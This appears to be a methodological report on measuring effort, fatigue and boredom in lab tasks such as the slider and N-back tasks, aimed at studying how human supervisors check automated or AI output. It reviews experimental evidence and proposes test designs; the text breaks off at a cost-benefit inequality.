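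If a task measures effort, output should rise with pay, people should avoid harder versions, and the results should agree with other measures of effort. Scores should not merely reflect ability or speed. They should be similar when the same person repeats the task, and they should predict what people do outside the laboratory. How much each of these criteria matters depends on the purpose. Scores that vary from week to week are acceptable for comparing the average effort of two groups, but not for picking out careful supervisors.

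### Response to pay

If output measures effort, people should produce more when they are paid more per item. *The Slider Task* (Araujo, Carbone and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a task in which participants drag 48 sliders to their midpoints. Each of 148 students worked at a single piece rate for ten two-minute rounds.

| Pay per slider | Students | Average sliders per round | Average pay per hour |
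|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 42 | 26.1 | $3.92 |
| 2 cents | 43 | 26.6 | $15.95 |
| 8 cents | 63 | 27.3 | $65.46 |

When pay rose sixteenfold, output rose by less than 5 percent. After adjusting for practice, the researchers estimated that the whole increase in pay added about one slider per round. Students gained more than four sliders between the first round and the last, and the standard deviation between students was about 3.5. Even with pay differences this large, an experimenter would need about 90 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect. So if a slider experiment with 30 people per group finds that some other change makes no difference to effort, that result is only weak evidence that the change has no effect.

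Gill and Prowse's original slider experiment suggested a stronger response, with the same increase in pay predicting about 3.3 more sliders. However, their participants competed in pairs for prizes that changed from round to round. Someone who sees a large prize after a small one may work harder because they think the experimenter expects it. Some participants may also have held back to avoid reducing their opponent's chance of winning. When Araujo and colleagues left out the six least productive of the 60 participants they analysed, the estimate fell to 2.7 sliders.

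Araujo and colleagues propose comparing people who each see only one rate of pay. The difference in output between pay rates should be large compared with differences due to ability and practice. The slider task in its usual form fails this test.

### Something better to do

If scores don't change with pay, there are at least two possible explanations. Participants may already be trying as hard as they can at the lowest pay rate, in which case the score might still measure effort under different conditions. It's also possible that trying harder doesn't get more sliders into place, and then the score can't measure effort.

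The ten researchers had tried the task themselves without pay. They all wanted to beat their own best scores, and were frustrated when extra effort didn't help. They noted that "the alternative to solving sliders was to do nothing at all". Three-quarters of their participants said they would not have done less at any lower piece rate.

Goerg, Kube and Radbruch (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Incentive Schemes in the Presence of Implicit Effort Costs*, varied what 288 participants could do instead of working. The task was to adjust sliders in sets of five for up to 40 minutes. Some participants had to stay with nothing else to do, some could browse the internet, and others could leave whenever they liked. Within each group, the researchers used four pay schemes: 2 cents per set, 10 cents per set, a €5 bonus for completing 50 sets, or a €10 bonus for completing 100.

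Participants with no alternative produced 22 percent more than those who could browse and 34 percent more than those who could leave. Their output was similar under all four pay schemes, even though nobody reached the target of 100 sets. They kept adjusting sliders for a bonus they had no realistic chance of earning, probably because the only other choice was to sit still. When participants could browse or leave, output varied with pay.

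This suggests that a flat response can come from the setting, and that the slider task may work better when people have something else to do. But total output depends on both how long and how hard people work. Someone who leaves after 20 minutes may produce half as much as someone who stays for 40, even if both concentrate equally hard. Experimenters should also look at output per minute of work, especially if they are studying supervisors who can't leave but can stop paying attention.

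An alternative activity doesn't always lower output. In *Why real leisure really matters*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Schniter (2014) found that internet access reduced output under team pay but not under individual pay. Output was higher under individual pay than under team pay in every period only when participants could browse. Similarly, Goerg and colleagues found that their alternatives made no significant difference at 10 cents per set. Alternatives probably matter most when extra work earns little, as it does for a salaried supervisor, who usually earns nothing more for an additional check.

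Experimenters should worry if output stays flat over a wide range of pay when participants know that they may do something else. Participants at home always have alternatives, so online experiments provide a useful comparison. In *The slider task*, Pinna and Vannozzi (2026) registered in February 2026 an online experiment with the same three piece rates, to compare the effect of pay with earlier laboratory results.

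### Response to load

People should give up more money to avoid a more demanding version of a task, as they did with the N-back.

Experimenters can also look for avoidance without offering money. In the Demand Selection Task, participants repeatedly choose between two coloured balls, and each choice produces a digit. If the digit is blue, they report whether it is above or below 5, and if it is yellow, they report whether it is odd or even. The rule changes on 90 percent of trials with one ball and 10 percent with the other, but experimenters don't tell participants this. Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues found that participants preferred the ball with fewer changes on average (*Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, 2023). However, someone who chooses both balls equally often may not mind switching rules or may not have noticed the difference.

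A counting task may not measure effort if the price supervisors ask for stays the same as the grids get larger. A rising price isn't sufficient evidence that it does, because larger grids also take longer and produce more mistakes. A supervisor may ask for more money to recount 300 cells than 150 because it takes twice as long, or because they expect to get the total wrong and lose the reward. Experimenters can fix the length of the session and, as in the N-back studies, pay for maintained effort instead of correct answers.

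A price that falls as load rises isn't necessarily a failure, because the easiest version may also be the most boring. Mækelæ and colleagues suggest reducing this problem with the N-back by offering a choice between the 2-back and the 3-back.

### Agreement with other measures

If several tasks measure a person's general willingness to think hard, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Mækelæ and colleagues tested this in six studies with 663 people, most of them students. They used the Demand Selection Task, effort discounting with the N-back, and a set of reasoning problems meant to reward careful thought over a quick answer. Participants also completed the Need for Cognition scale, an 18-item questionnaire about enjoying mental work, with statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems".

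The table shows average correlations across the studies. A correlation of 1 means one score rises in exact proportion to the other, and 0 means they have no such relationship. A higher discounting score means the participant gave up less money to avoid harder work.

| | Effort discounting | Reasoning | Choosing the demanding ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for Cognition | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Working memory | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
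| Effort discounting | – | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning | 0.07 | – | 0.04 |

None of the correlations between the three tasks was statistically significant. Need for Cognition was related to discounting and reasoning but accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in each. The researchers concluded that the three tasks don't measure the same thing and that findings from one shouldn't be applied to another. They recommended using several tasks and asking participants how much effort they felt they made.

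Noisy scores can make two closely related measures look unrelated. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' retest correlations, which show how well scores from one occasion agree with scores from another. The retest correlations are 0.80 for discounting and 0.54 for ball choices, so the corrected correlation is 0.063 / √(0.80 × 0.54) ≈ 0.10. Correcting the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, 0.158, gives only 0.24. The retest figures come from small samples, but a strong relationship is unlikely to have been missed because of noise.

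The tasks may still measure effort despite the weak correlations. Someone may hate switching between rules but not mind remembering letters, in which case each task could correctly measure a different dislike. An experimenter therefore shouldn't use a person's price for the N-back as a substitute for their price for recounting.

Need for Cognition is also a questionable standard for tedious work. A person who loves complex problems may find counting zeros unbearable, so a low or even negative correlation wouldn't show that a counting task fails to measure effort. It would be more informative to price the same work with two methods, such as a price list and effort discounting for 30 recounts. If the two sets of prices were unrelated after allowing for noise, at least one method would be measuring something other than the cost of effort.

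### Ability and speed

One of the reasoning problems concerns three people, each of whom always tells the truth or always lies. A says that B is a liar, and B says that A and C are of the same type. C is a liar whether or not A tells the truth. One participant may see this at once and score a point, another may score the same point after working through both cases for several minutes, and a third may work just as long and score nothing.

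Scores on these problems had the strongest correlation with working memory, and people who scored higher tended to rate the problems as less mentally demanding. Mækelæ and colleagues therefore advise caution about using such problems to measure effort. Ability seems to matter less for effort discounting, which had a weaker relationship with working memory. That relationship fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers accounted for Need for Cognition, the other tasks and perceived effort.

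Separating ability from effort is difficult because ability tests require effort too. The researchers measured working memory by how well participants did in the N-back practice rounds. Someone who didn't try during practice would appear to have poor working memory, and might later give up a lot of money to avoid the harder levels. The correlation between memory scores and money given up would then come partly from differences in effort.

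Baseline tests of speed can also reflect effort as well as ability. Goerg and colleagues measured ability with five unpaid minutes on the slider task, so that differences in pay could not affect the measure. But someone who dislikes the task may work slowly even then, and adjusting for their speed would remove part of the difference in effort that the experimenter wants to find. A short, well-paid baseline is probably better, because most people can concentrate for a few minutes when they have a good reason to.

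A proxy for effort fails if people of equal ability score the same on it even when their effort differs. To test recounting, an experimenter could compare participants who count at the same speed and see whether those with more reason to check correct more of the program's mistakes.

### Scores on a second occasion

A score meant to describe a person should be similar when that person repeats the task. Mækelæ and colleagues tested 39 people on the Demand Selection Task twice, four to eight weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.54, which they call poor. In separate experiments, the correlation was 0.70 for similar reasoning problems and averaged 0.80 for effort discounting, although only 27 people took the discounting test.

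If scores follow a bell curve, a retest correlation of 0.54 means that about 68 percent of people who score above average the first time will do so again, compared with 50 percent by chance. With a correlation of 0.80, about 80 percent will. A task with a correlation of 0.54 is therefore a poor way to choose individual supervisors, but it can still measure an average preference. Thus the Demand Selection Task can show that people tend to avoid switching rules without reliably showing who avoids it most.

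High agreement between sessions doesn't show that a task measures effort, since counting speed may be just as stable. Low agreement can reflect a real change, for example if someone slept badly before the second session, so experimenters should keep conditions similar. They should also compare the average from each session, as well as checking the correlation. If everyone asks for 50p more the second time, the correlation may be perfect even though the first price was a poor guide to what people would accept later.

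### Prediction outside the laboratory

A task can pass all these tests and still poorly predict what people do elsewhere. Mækelæ and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which effort discounting was unrelated to academic achievement. Predicting real outcomes also isn't enough to show that a task measures effort. Performance on reasoning problems is linked to several such outcomes, but people who reason well may do better in life for reasons other than effort.

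Adamo and Cantarella examined whether people respond to pay the same way in an experiment as in their ordinary work. Their participants earn money on Prolific, where researchers offer paid studies and workers choose which to take. The workers reported how much they would like to earn in five minutes, and this set the pay per emoji grid in one of three sequences. In the other two, pay was 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent above or below that rate. Workers could quit a sequence at any time.

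For comparison, the researchers used the last week in which each worker had been active on Prolific. Workers reported how much they had expected to earn, how many studies they had expected to complete and how many hours they had worked. They copied their actual earnings and number of studies from the platform's records. The researchers then estimated how working time responded when pay differed from what each worker had expected. They expressed this as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in working time when pay rises by 1 percent.

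| | Emoji task | Ordinary week, pay per study | Ordinary week, pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pay | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Unexpected change in pay, up or down | 1.15 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Workers responded similarly to expected pay in the emoji task and in an ordinary week, but unexpected changes in pay had a much weaker effect in an ordinary week. This gap remained when the researchers compared the same workers in both settings, and it came mainly from pay that was lower than expected. When pay was 10 percent below expectations, people reduced their work by about 14 percent in the emoji task and by less than 2 percent in an ordinary week. They responded similarly to unexpectedly high pay in both settings.

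Estimating the weekly figures was difficult because workers reported their own hours. Someone who overstates their hours appears to have worked a lot for low hourly pay, which can make it look as if higher pay leads to less work. The simplest estimate of the response to expected hourly pay was negative, at −0.71. The researchers corrected for this with data that didn't depend on workers' memory of their hours, such as the time their phones had logged on social media. Workers also reported their expected pay after the week ended, when they might have remembered it as closer to what they earned, so the researchers checked their results against several other questions about expected pay.

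Adamo and Cantarella attribute the gap to attention. The emoji task displayed the pay throughout, but in an ordinary week workers have to keep track of it themselves. The researchers compared what workers remembered earning with what the platform had recorded. For workers who remembered correctly, the estimated response to unexpected pay in the ordinary week was 1.00 per study or 0.89 per hour, not reliably different from about 1.13 in the emoji task. Workers with less accurate memories responded more weakly in the ordinary week but about as strongly in the emoji task. The researchers also searched 120 possible influences, and memory for earnings was the only one selected that affected the response to unexpected pay in the ordinary week.

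This explanation is plausible, but people who remember their earnings may differ in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that attention causes the difference. Showing a random half of workers a running total of their weekly pay would be a more direct test.

Another result suggests that the experiment's design contributed to the gap. In the first emoji sequence, the response to unexpected pay was only 0.35, about the same as in the ordinary week, but it rose to 1.49 in the later sequences. Adamo and Cantarella think that workers were learning how pay varied. As in the original slider experiment, someone who sees several rates in one session may react more strongly than someone who sees only one. But the explanation can't simply be a contrast with the previous rate, because the previous rate had almost no effect once the researchers accounted for how far pay differed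 from what the worker had said they expected.

The emoji task therefore predicts the average response to expected pay well, at least for similar work on the same platform. The comparison doesn't show that a worker who quits the grids early also works fewer hours in an ordinary week. Before using a task to predict how individuals behave, a researcher would have to compare each person's score with their behaviour outside the experiment. The task would fail this test if the two were unrelated.

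### A checklist for the recounting task

Suppose an experimenter wants to test the recounting task before using it to study supervisors. Participants review the automated counter's totals for 40 minutes in a laboratory, and the main score is the share of wrong totals they correct. They are free to read magazines instead of counting. Offering internet access instead of magazines would be riskier, because participants could give the grids to a chatbot.

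Higher pay may not make participants recount more often, even if the task measures effort. If the program is right 90 percent of the time and participants' recounts are right 95 percent of the time, raising both the reward and the penalty from 10p to 20p only raises the average gain from a recount from 1p to 2p. Someone who needs a gain of at least 6p to make a recount worth the effort should skip it in both cases. During the pilot, the experimenter could raise the program's error rate to 30 percent and tell participants. Doubling the reward and penalty would then raise the average gain from 5p to 10p, so the same person should start to recount.

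| Test | What the experimenter does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Gives half the participants stakes of 10p and half 20p | Both groups correct about the same share of wrong totals |
| Load | Asks for prices for 30 recounts of 75, 150 and 300 cells in sessions of equal length | Prices don't rise with grid size |
| Agreement | Prices the same recounts with a price list and effort discounting | The two prices are unrelated |
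| Ability and speed | Measures counting speed first, with good pay | Higher stakes make no difference among people who count equally fast |
| Retest | Repeats the price list a month later | The correlation is about 0.5 or lower, or the average price changes a lot |
| Outside prediction | Compares prices with how often the same people check AI output at work | People with low prices check no more often than people with high prices |

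Suppose the share of wrong totals corrected rises from 35 percent at the lower stakes to 55 percent at the higher ones, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between participants. The difference is 0.8 standard deviations, well above the figure of about 0.3 for the sixteenfold increase in slider pay, so the task would pass the test of pay. If the prices for 30 recounts were £1.00, £1.80 and £3.20 for the three grid sizes, it would also pass the test of load.

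Now suppose the slow counters ask for twice as much per recount as the fast ones, like the two supervisors at the start of this section. Price per minute is the right measure of how much people dislike counting, and it is the same for both groups. Price per recount is the one to use for predicting which grids a supervisor will check, because each check takes a slow counter longer.

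## Telling fatigue from boredom and withdrawal

Suppose a supervisor corrects 55 percent of the automated counter's wrong totals in the first 20 minutes of an hour and 35 percent in the last 20. Fatigue, boredom and withdrawal could each explain the drop. If the supervisor can no longer concentrate well enough to count 150 cells, the employer should offer a break. If they are bored and thinking about something else, the employer should offer more varied work. If they have decided that recounting isn't worth the trouble for the money, the employer should offer better pay for catching errors.

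Fatigue, boredom and withdrawal overlap, since a tired supervisor may stop recounting while still able to do it. But fatigue builds up with work, while boredom can start in the first minute and should ease when the work changes to something interesting, even if the new work is demanding.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Resource depletion theorists think watching is hard work that gradually uses up a limited capacity for attention. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, explain that these theorists consider this capacity physiological and think rest restores it. This would explain why people often feel stressed and tired after a vigilance task.

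Underload theorists think the work is too monotonous to hold attention. In one version of the theory, people begin to respond automatically, and in another, their minds wander from the task. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists the tendency to mind-wander among the reasons some people's performance declines more than others'.

Kurzban and colleagues proposed the opportunity cost model in 2013. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) explains that, in this model, people can use attention and working memory for only a few things at once, but using them doesn't wear them out. The opportunity cost of watching a screen is the value of whatever else a person could be doing with their mind, such as planning a holiday. When the alternatives become more valuable than the task, continuing feels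 effortful and attention moves elsewhere. People may not be aware of making this comparison, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, so withdrawal need not be deliberate.

The explanations lead to different predictions when an experimenter changes something partway through a session:

| Change | Depletion | Underload | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Performance recovers, more so after a longer rest | Recovers if the break relieves the monotony | Recovers if people can do what they were missing |
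| Late pay rise | Recovers partly or briefly | Recovers | Recovers if the rise is large enough |
| Equally hard new task | Recovers only if the new task uses a different resource | Recovers | Recovers if the new task seems more worthwhile |
| Harder task | Declines faster | Declines more slowly if the task is more engaging | Declines faster unless pay rises too |

Rest could help under any of the three explanations, so recovery after a break does little to distinguish them. A late pay rise is more informative because it offers no rest and leaves the task just as monotonous.

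### Adding a rest

In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (McGarry, Neilson and colleagues, 2023), 32 people watched a simulated pressure gauge for 30 minutes. They pressed the space bar whenever the needle was 2.5 degrees off its normal position, which happened on one presentation in ten. One group saw 15 presentations a minute and the other about 50. They then had a break of nearly six minutes, when they looked at pictures of nature or cities, and watched the gauge for another ten minutes.

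On a sensitivity scale where 1 is perfect, the slower group's average fell from 0.94 in the first ten minutes to 0.91 in the third ten minutes, and the faster group's fell from 0.86 to 0.84. After the break, the averages were 0.91 for the slower group and 0.85 for the faster group. Across both groups, sensitivity was still lower than at the start and not reliably different from its level just before the break.

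This is a little surprising if rest restores a depleted resource. A depletion theorist could reply that six minutes was too short, or that looking at pictures on the same screen isn't very restful. The experiment also had no group that kept working, so performance might have fallen further without the break. The original decline was small, which left little to recover.

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) make nearly the opposite objection in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*. They argue that depletion theory can't fully explain why people sometimes recover quickly after a brief break. The theory is hard to test with rest breaks unless its defenders first specify how long recovery should take.

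### Paying for attention

*Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* (2020) reports two experiments in which Stijn Massar and colleagues paid people for fast responses in a vigilance task. In the first, 30 students stopped a running timer as quickly as they could, about 80 times in ten minutes. After an unpaid run, they did one run in which each response faster than their own earlier median earned 10 cents, and another in which they started with $8 and lost 10 cents for each response that was too slow.

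Both kinds of pay made students faster. They beat their earlier median time on about 60 percent of trials, whether they were earning money or avoiding losses. Their pupils were also larger during the second before each target than in the unpaid run, which the researchers took as a sign of greater effort. Pupil size was about the same for gains and losses. Results were similar in a second experiment, where 30 other students saw gain, loss and unpaid trials in mixed order.

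Responses slowed and pupils shrank over each run, and neither trend differed significantly between paid and unpaid trials. Pay improved performance without clearly reducing the decline. Depletion theorists would expect this, because people can use more of their capacity and still deplete it. With only 30 people in each experiment, though, a moderate difference in the rate of decline could have gone undetected.

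Students then chose between a longer watch of 5, 10, 20 or 30 minutes for $10 and a one-minute watch for less. In the loss version, the researchers told them they could receive $10 but would lose part of it if they chose one minute. The final payments were the same in the gain and loss versions, and everyone had to stay for 30 minutes whatever they chose. Students were more willing to accept the longer watch when the shorter one meant a loss. In the first experiment, this difference was clear only among those who saw the gain version first, but it appeared again in the second experiment, which mixed the two versions.

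The threat of a loss made students more willing to take on a long watch, but it didn't make them respond faster than a gain did. A supervisor who agrees to a longer shift may not be any more attentive during it, so the price people accept for monitoring can't replace a measure of how hard they work once they start.

Esterman and colleagues noted a problem with using steady pay to test the opportunity cost model. As a session goes on, participants have less money left to win or lose, so they may have less reason to concentrate. This objection assumes that people care about the total still at stake. Someone who cares only about the 10 cents for the next response has the same incentive throughout.

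Esterman and colleagues used the gradual version of the continuous performance task, in which people press a key for city scenes but not for mountains. Thirty-six participants did it twice, starting each time with $18. In one condition, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, marked with a green outline. The researchers said this mountain could appear at any time but showed it only after ten minutes, so that the total at stake stayed constant until then.

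When losses were small, sensitivity (d′) fell by about 0.08 a minute among participants who did that version first. The prospect of one large loss reduced the decline, especially among those who did that version second. This favours the opportunity cost model over simple depletion. However, the incentive may have grown during the task. If participants knew roughly how long the task would last, each minute without the special mountain should have made them think it more likely to appear soon. They may therefore have tried harder, which could hide a loss of capacity.

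### Raising pay late

Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which participants worked on a task for two hours. Over that time, their performance fell and their pupils widened less in response to each stimulus. Both measures recovered once money was at stake, which seems to show that participants still had the capacity to do the task.

Recovery was less complete in *Sustaining Attention for a Prolonged Duration Affects Dynamic Organizations*. The researchers used EEG to measure how closely signals from different areas of the scalp were linked. These links weakened during an hour of sustained attention. Most recovered when the researchers offered extra money in the last 20 minutes, but one did not, and another recovered for only ten minutes. The researchers suggest that people weigh the reward against the energy they have left, an explanation that combines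 parts of the depletion and opportunity cost explanations.

Even a full recovery after a pay rise is consistent with depletion. Suppose a person's capacity falls from 100 units to 70 over an hour, and they use 60 percent of it throughout. Their effort falls from 60 units to 42. If a pay rise then persuades them to use 90 percent, their effort rises to 63 units, slightly more than at the start, although their capacity is still only 70.

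The experimenter therefore needs a group that receives the higher pay from the beginning. In this example, that group would start at 90 units, and the difference between 90 and 63 would show the loss. Without this group, recovery after a pay rise shows only that people had been withholding some effort.

Evidence from feedback has the same problem. Robison and colleagues had 595 students watch for a zero among forward and backward Ds that flashed for 40 milliseconds. The students paused for ten seconds every 90 trials, and half of them saw their accuracy score during the pause. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Some of this difference arose because the feedback group improved after its first feedback screen. Both groups declined from the second block to the last, but the feedback group declined less.

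A second experiment with 99 students doubled the task to 18 minutes, and feedback again reduced the decline. Robison and colleagues argue that depletion can't explain this, because seeing an accuracy score shouldn't restore a depleted resource. But if feedback leads people to use a growing share of their remaining capacity, their performance can stay level while that capacity shrinks. In the example above, raising the share used from 60 to 86 percent over the hour would keep effort at about 60 units.

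In a third experiment, however, with 281 students at another university, feedback did not significantly affect performance or its decline. These students performed better overall, and the researchers suspected that differences in reasoning ability might explain the result. In all three groups, students felt less motivated at the end than at the start. Falling motivation could cause poorer performance, but students could also have lost motivation because they found the task increasingly difficult.

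### Changing the task or making it harder

If depletion causes the decline, people should get worse faster on harder tasks. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which accuracy fell more when people had to remember locations or hold both spatial and verbal information in mind. This is evidence against simple underload, because more mental work should, if anything, relieve boredom. It is weaker evidence against the opportunity cost model, because a task that occupies more of a person's mind also leaves less room for other things they might want to think about.

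Faster presentation also makes a monitoring task more demanding. In the pressure gauge experiment, people who saw 50 presentations a minute had lower sensitivity throughout than people who saw 15, but their sensitivity didn't fall significantly faster. Each group had only about 16 people, so this is weak evidence against depletion.

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, looked for signs of all three explanations by giving people two tasks at once. Across two experiments, 123 participants responded to targets while doing a tracking task based on driving, in sessions of about 12 minutes that included both fast and slow presentation. They reasoned that overload should cause performance to decline when targets come quickly, and underload when they come slowly. If people were reallocating attention according to its value, one task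 might improve while the other got worse.

The timing of the decline differed between measures and presentation rates, especially when targets came faster. The researchers concluded that all three explanations had some support. That may be right, but their test makes it hard to reject any of them. They treat a decline at fast rates as evidence of overload and a decline at slow rates as evidence of underload, even though people could lose interest at either rate.

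Changing the task could separate boredom from fatigue more clearly. After 40 minutes of recounting, one group could continue, another could rest, and a third could switch to proofreading that rested people find equally demanding. All three groups would then do more recounting. Boredom would be the more likely explanation if proofreading restored performance as much as rest did, and fatigue would be more likely if only rest helped. Participants should practise both tasks beforehand, and the experimenter should check that they don't enjoy proofreading more.

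Even then, a depletion theorist could say that counting and proofreading use different resources. Some researchers already think that spatial and verbal memory have separate limits, so this reply wouldn't be purely ad hoc. The theorist should specify before the experiment which tasks share a resource.

### Asking about workload

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most common questionnaire about workload. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales:

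| Scale | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task required |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt |
| Performance | How well they think they did, with 0 for very well and 100 for very badly |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well |
| Frustration | How stressed, discouraged or annoyed they felt |

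The "raw" score is the average of the six scales. In the weighted version, people also judge how much each scale contributed to the workload. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, report a 2015 survey by Rebecca Grier of 174 monitoring tasks. The average score was 52, and the middle half of scores lay between 40 and 63. Driving a car averaged about 42. People therefore tend to find monitoring fairly demanding even when they have little to do, which counts somewhat against the view that monitoring is simply too undemanding. An underload theorist could reply that fighting boredom also takes effort.

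Said and colleagues tested the questionnaire with 1,160 ratings from anaesthetists, intensive care doctors and nurses. Scores were higher when the researchers distracted participants with arithmetic and lower when participants got the task right. We would expect this from a measure of workload, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire measures fatigue. In some tasks, participants saw patients' vital signs for only 3 to 30 seconds. Scores were about 6 points lower in the second half of the tasks, probably because of practice. In a longer session, practice could hide growing fatigue.

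The researchers left out physical demand, so their average of 55 for conventional monitors is hard to compare with the survey's 52. For example, six ratings of 70, 10, 50, 30, 70 and 40 average 45, but without the 10 for physical demand they average 52.

None of the six scales measures tiredness, boredom or mind-wandering. A supervisor who struggled with every grid and one who just wanted to leave might both report a lot of effort and frustration. Experimenters should therefore ask participants separately how tired and how bored they are, at both the start and the end. They can also interrupt occasionally to ask what participants were thinking about just before, although each interruption gives participants a small break from the task.

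### Pupils, heartbeats and brain activity

Pupils widen with effort, so measuring them doesn't rely on self-report. But smaller pupils late in a watch could mean that people can't make the effort or that they no longer want to. Raising pay while measuring pupil size is more informative. If pupils widen and performance recovers, people were holding back. If performance stays low despite wider pupils, they are probably trying without success. Light also affects pupils, so the display should be equally bright throughout. The measurement can also fail, as it did for 8 of the 30 students in Massar's second experiment.

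McGarry and colleagues used heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, as a sign of how well the nervous system regulates thinking and emotion. After excluding one person with implausible readings, they found that about 83 percent of the variation in their measure came from stable differences between people. The average trend during the watch was unclear because variability rose in some people and fell in others at the same points. A single reading is therefore weak evidence of a supervisor's state, and even a change from that person's own baseline has no agreed meaning.

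McGarry and colleagues found that these trends were related to how much a person's performance declined. Adding the size of the decline to their model raised the share of variation it explained from about 4 to 8 percent. They caution that such a relationship doesn't support one theory of vigilance over another, since both effort and disengagement could affect the heart.

EEG can come closer to showing where attention is. The editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes work by Zheng and colleagues that found different patterns of synchronised brain activity when people were on task and when their minds were wandering. This could help explain why a supervisor missed a particular error, but it wouldn't show why their mind had wandered, because a tired person and one who thinks the task is pointless may both daydream. The EEG study of the late pay rise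 found one effect of reward on trials that participants got right but not on misses, which matter most in oversight.

### Eye movements in a supervisory task

Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate short-term disengagement from changes over a long session. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. They watched the aircraft's altitude, speed, heading and flap position, all of which drifted slightly. Occasionally, one of these values changed by a larger amount for three seconds. Participants marked the autopilot's action as correct if the change was in the same direction as the previous large change, and as wrong otherwise.

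The wait between large changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed participants would disengage more during longer waits, and used time on task to study reduced vigilance. They made short waits much more common than long ones, so the chance of a change in the next few seconds stayed about the same however long a participant had already waited. Otherwise, participants might have become more ready to respond as the wait went on.

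Participants responded more slowly after longer waits. If the researchers' model uses seconds, as it appears to, the difference between the shortest and longest waits was about a quarter of a second. Accuracy was 90 percent and didn't clearly change with the length of the wait or the time on task. Responses didn't slow over the session and may have become slightly faster.

The researchers recorded eye movements in the last four seconds before each large change, when participants saw only the small drifts. Their models imply roughly these differences:

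| Eye measure | Longest wait compared with shortest | Last tenth of the session compared with first |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid eye movements (saccades) | 10% fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations | 9% fewer | No clear change |
| Total fixation time | 3% longer | 6% shorter |
| Blinks | 17% fewer | 64% more |
| Total blink time | No clear change | 22% longer |
| Eyelid opening | No clear change | 2% narrower |

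During long waits, participants looked around less and blinked less. Late in the session, they looked around about as often as before but blinked much more. The change in eyelid opening was uncertain, because it disappeared when the researchers allowed the trend to differ between people. The shorter fixation time may be a side effect of blinking, since keeping the eyes closed for more of a four-second period leaves less time to look at anything.

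This is good reason to think that the two changes are different, but less reason to accept the researchers' names for them. The researchers didn't ask participants whether their minds had wandered during the long waits. They acknowledge that people may have been slower because they were less ready to press a key. Participants also had to remember the direction of the previous change for longer, so longer waits made the task harder as well as duller.

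More blinking late in the session could come from fatigue, boredom or sore eyes. The researchers think fatigue and boredom are unlikely because responses didn't slow down. But practice or extra effort can keep responses fast as people tire, so this isn't a strong argument.

Accuracy may also have declined without anyone noticing, because the researchers left out trials with no response, which they put at about 10 percent. Twelve people with 152 responses each should have produced 1,824, but the analysis included only 1,533, or 16 percent fewer. If the missing responses were all missed changes, participants correctly judged about 76 percent of changes instead of 90. Failing to respond is often a supervisor's most serious mistake, and we can't tell from the reported accuracy whether participants did it more often as the session went on.

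Ficarella and colleagues tested whether eye movements could predict if a response would be fast or slow. The best predictions were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is far too inaccurate for an alarm that warns supervisors when their attention is slipping. The researchers suggest replicating the study with pilots in a flight simulator, which would show whether the same eye patterns appear outside a small group of young volunteers.

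### Making a score more informative

A falling score in a counting or detection task shows that monitoring has got worse, but it is weak evidence of fatigue. A steady score is also weak evidence that people are fresh, as the increase in blinking during the autopilot task suggests. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the vigilance decrement, and that attention, motivation, mind-wandering and the environment all contribute. If so, experimenters should try to find out how much each contributes to the decrement in their own task.

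Counting tasks have an advantage here because experimenters can measure effort separately from accuracy. If supervisors must type in their own total whenever they recount a grid, the experimenter can see how many grids they recount and how many totals they get right. A supervisor who recounts fewer grids but is as accurate as before has probably withdrawn. One who recounts just as many but makes more mistakes may be tired or distracted. Eye tracking is more valuable in a detection task, where a miss can mean that someone wasn't looking or that they looked but didn't notice the target.

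A late pay rise would help with either kind of task, but it has to be large enough. With the automated counter, a recount gains the supervisor only 1p on average at stakes of 10p and 2p at stakes of 20p. If the effort of recounting is as unwelcome as losing 0.5p at the start and 6p after an hour, they should recount at first and stop later, even if the stakes double to 20p. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that they could no longer recount. At stakes of £1, a recount gains 10p on average, which is enough to persuade them to do it if they still can.

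The best design would have one group work for 10p throughout, another for £1 throughout, and a third for 10p until a surprise rise to £1 after 40 minutes. A fourth group, also paid 10p, could rest at that point. If the third group then recounted as many grids, as accurately, as the £1 group did when fresh, there would be little sign of lost capacity. If the third group's accuracy stayed low but the fourth group's recovered after the rest, fatigue would be the better explanation. The higher pay should last at least 20 minutes, because even an exhausted person may manage to concentrate for five.

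## When supervisors pay to check an AI system

Once an experimenter knows what a recount costs a supervisor, for example from a price list, they can predict when the supervisor will do one. A supervisor who cares only about money and effort should check an output when

p × q × B > c.

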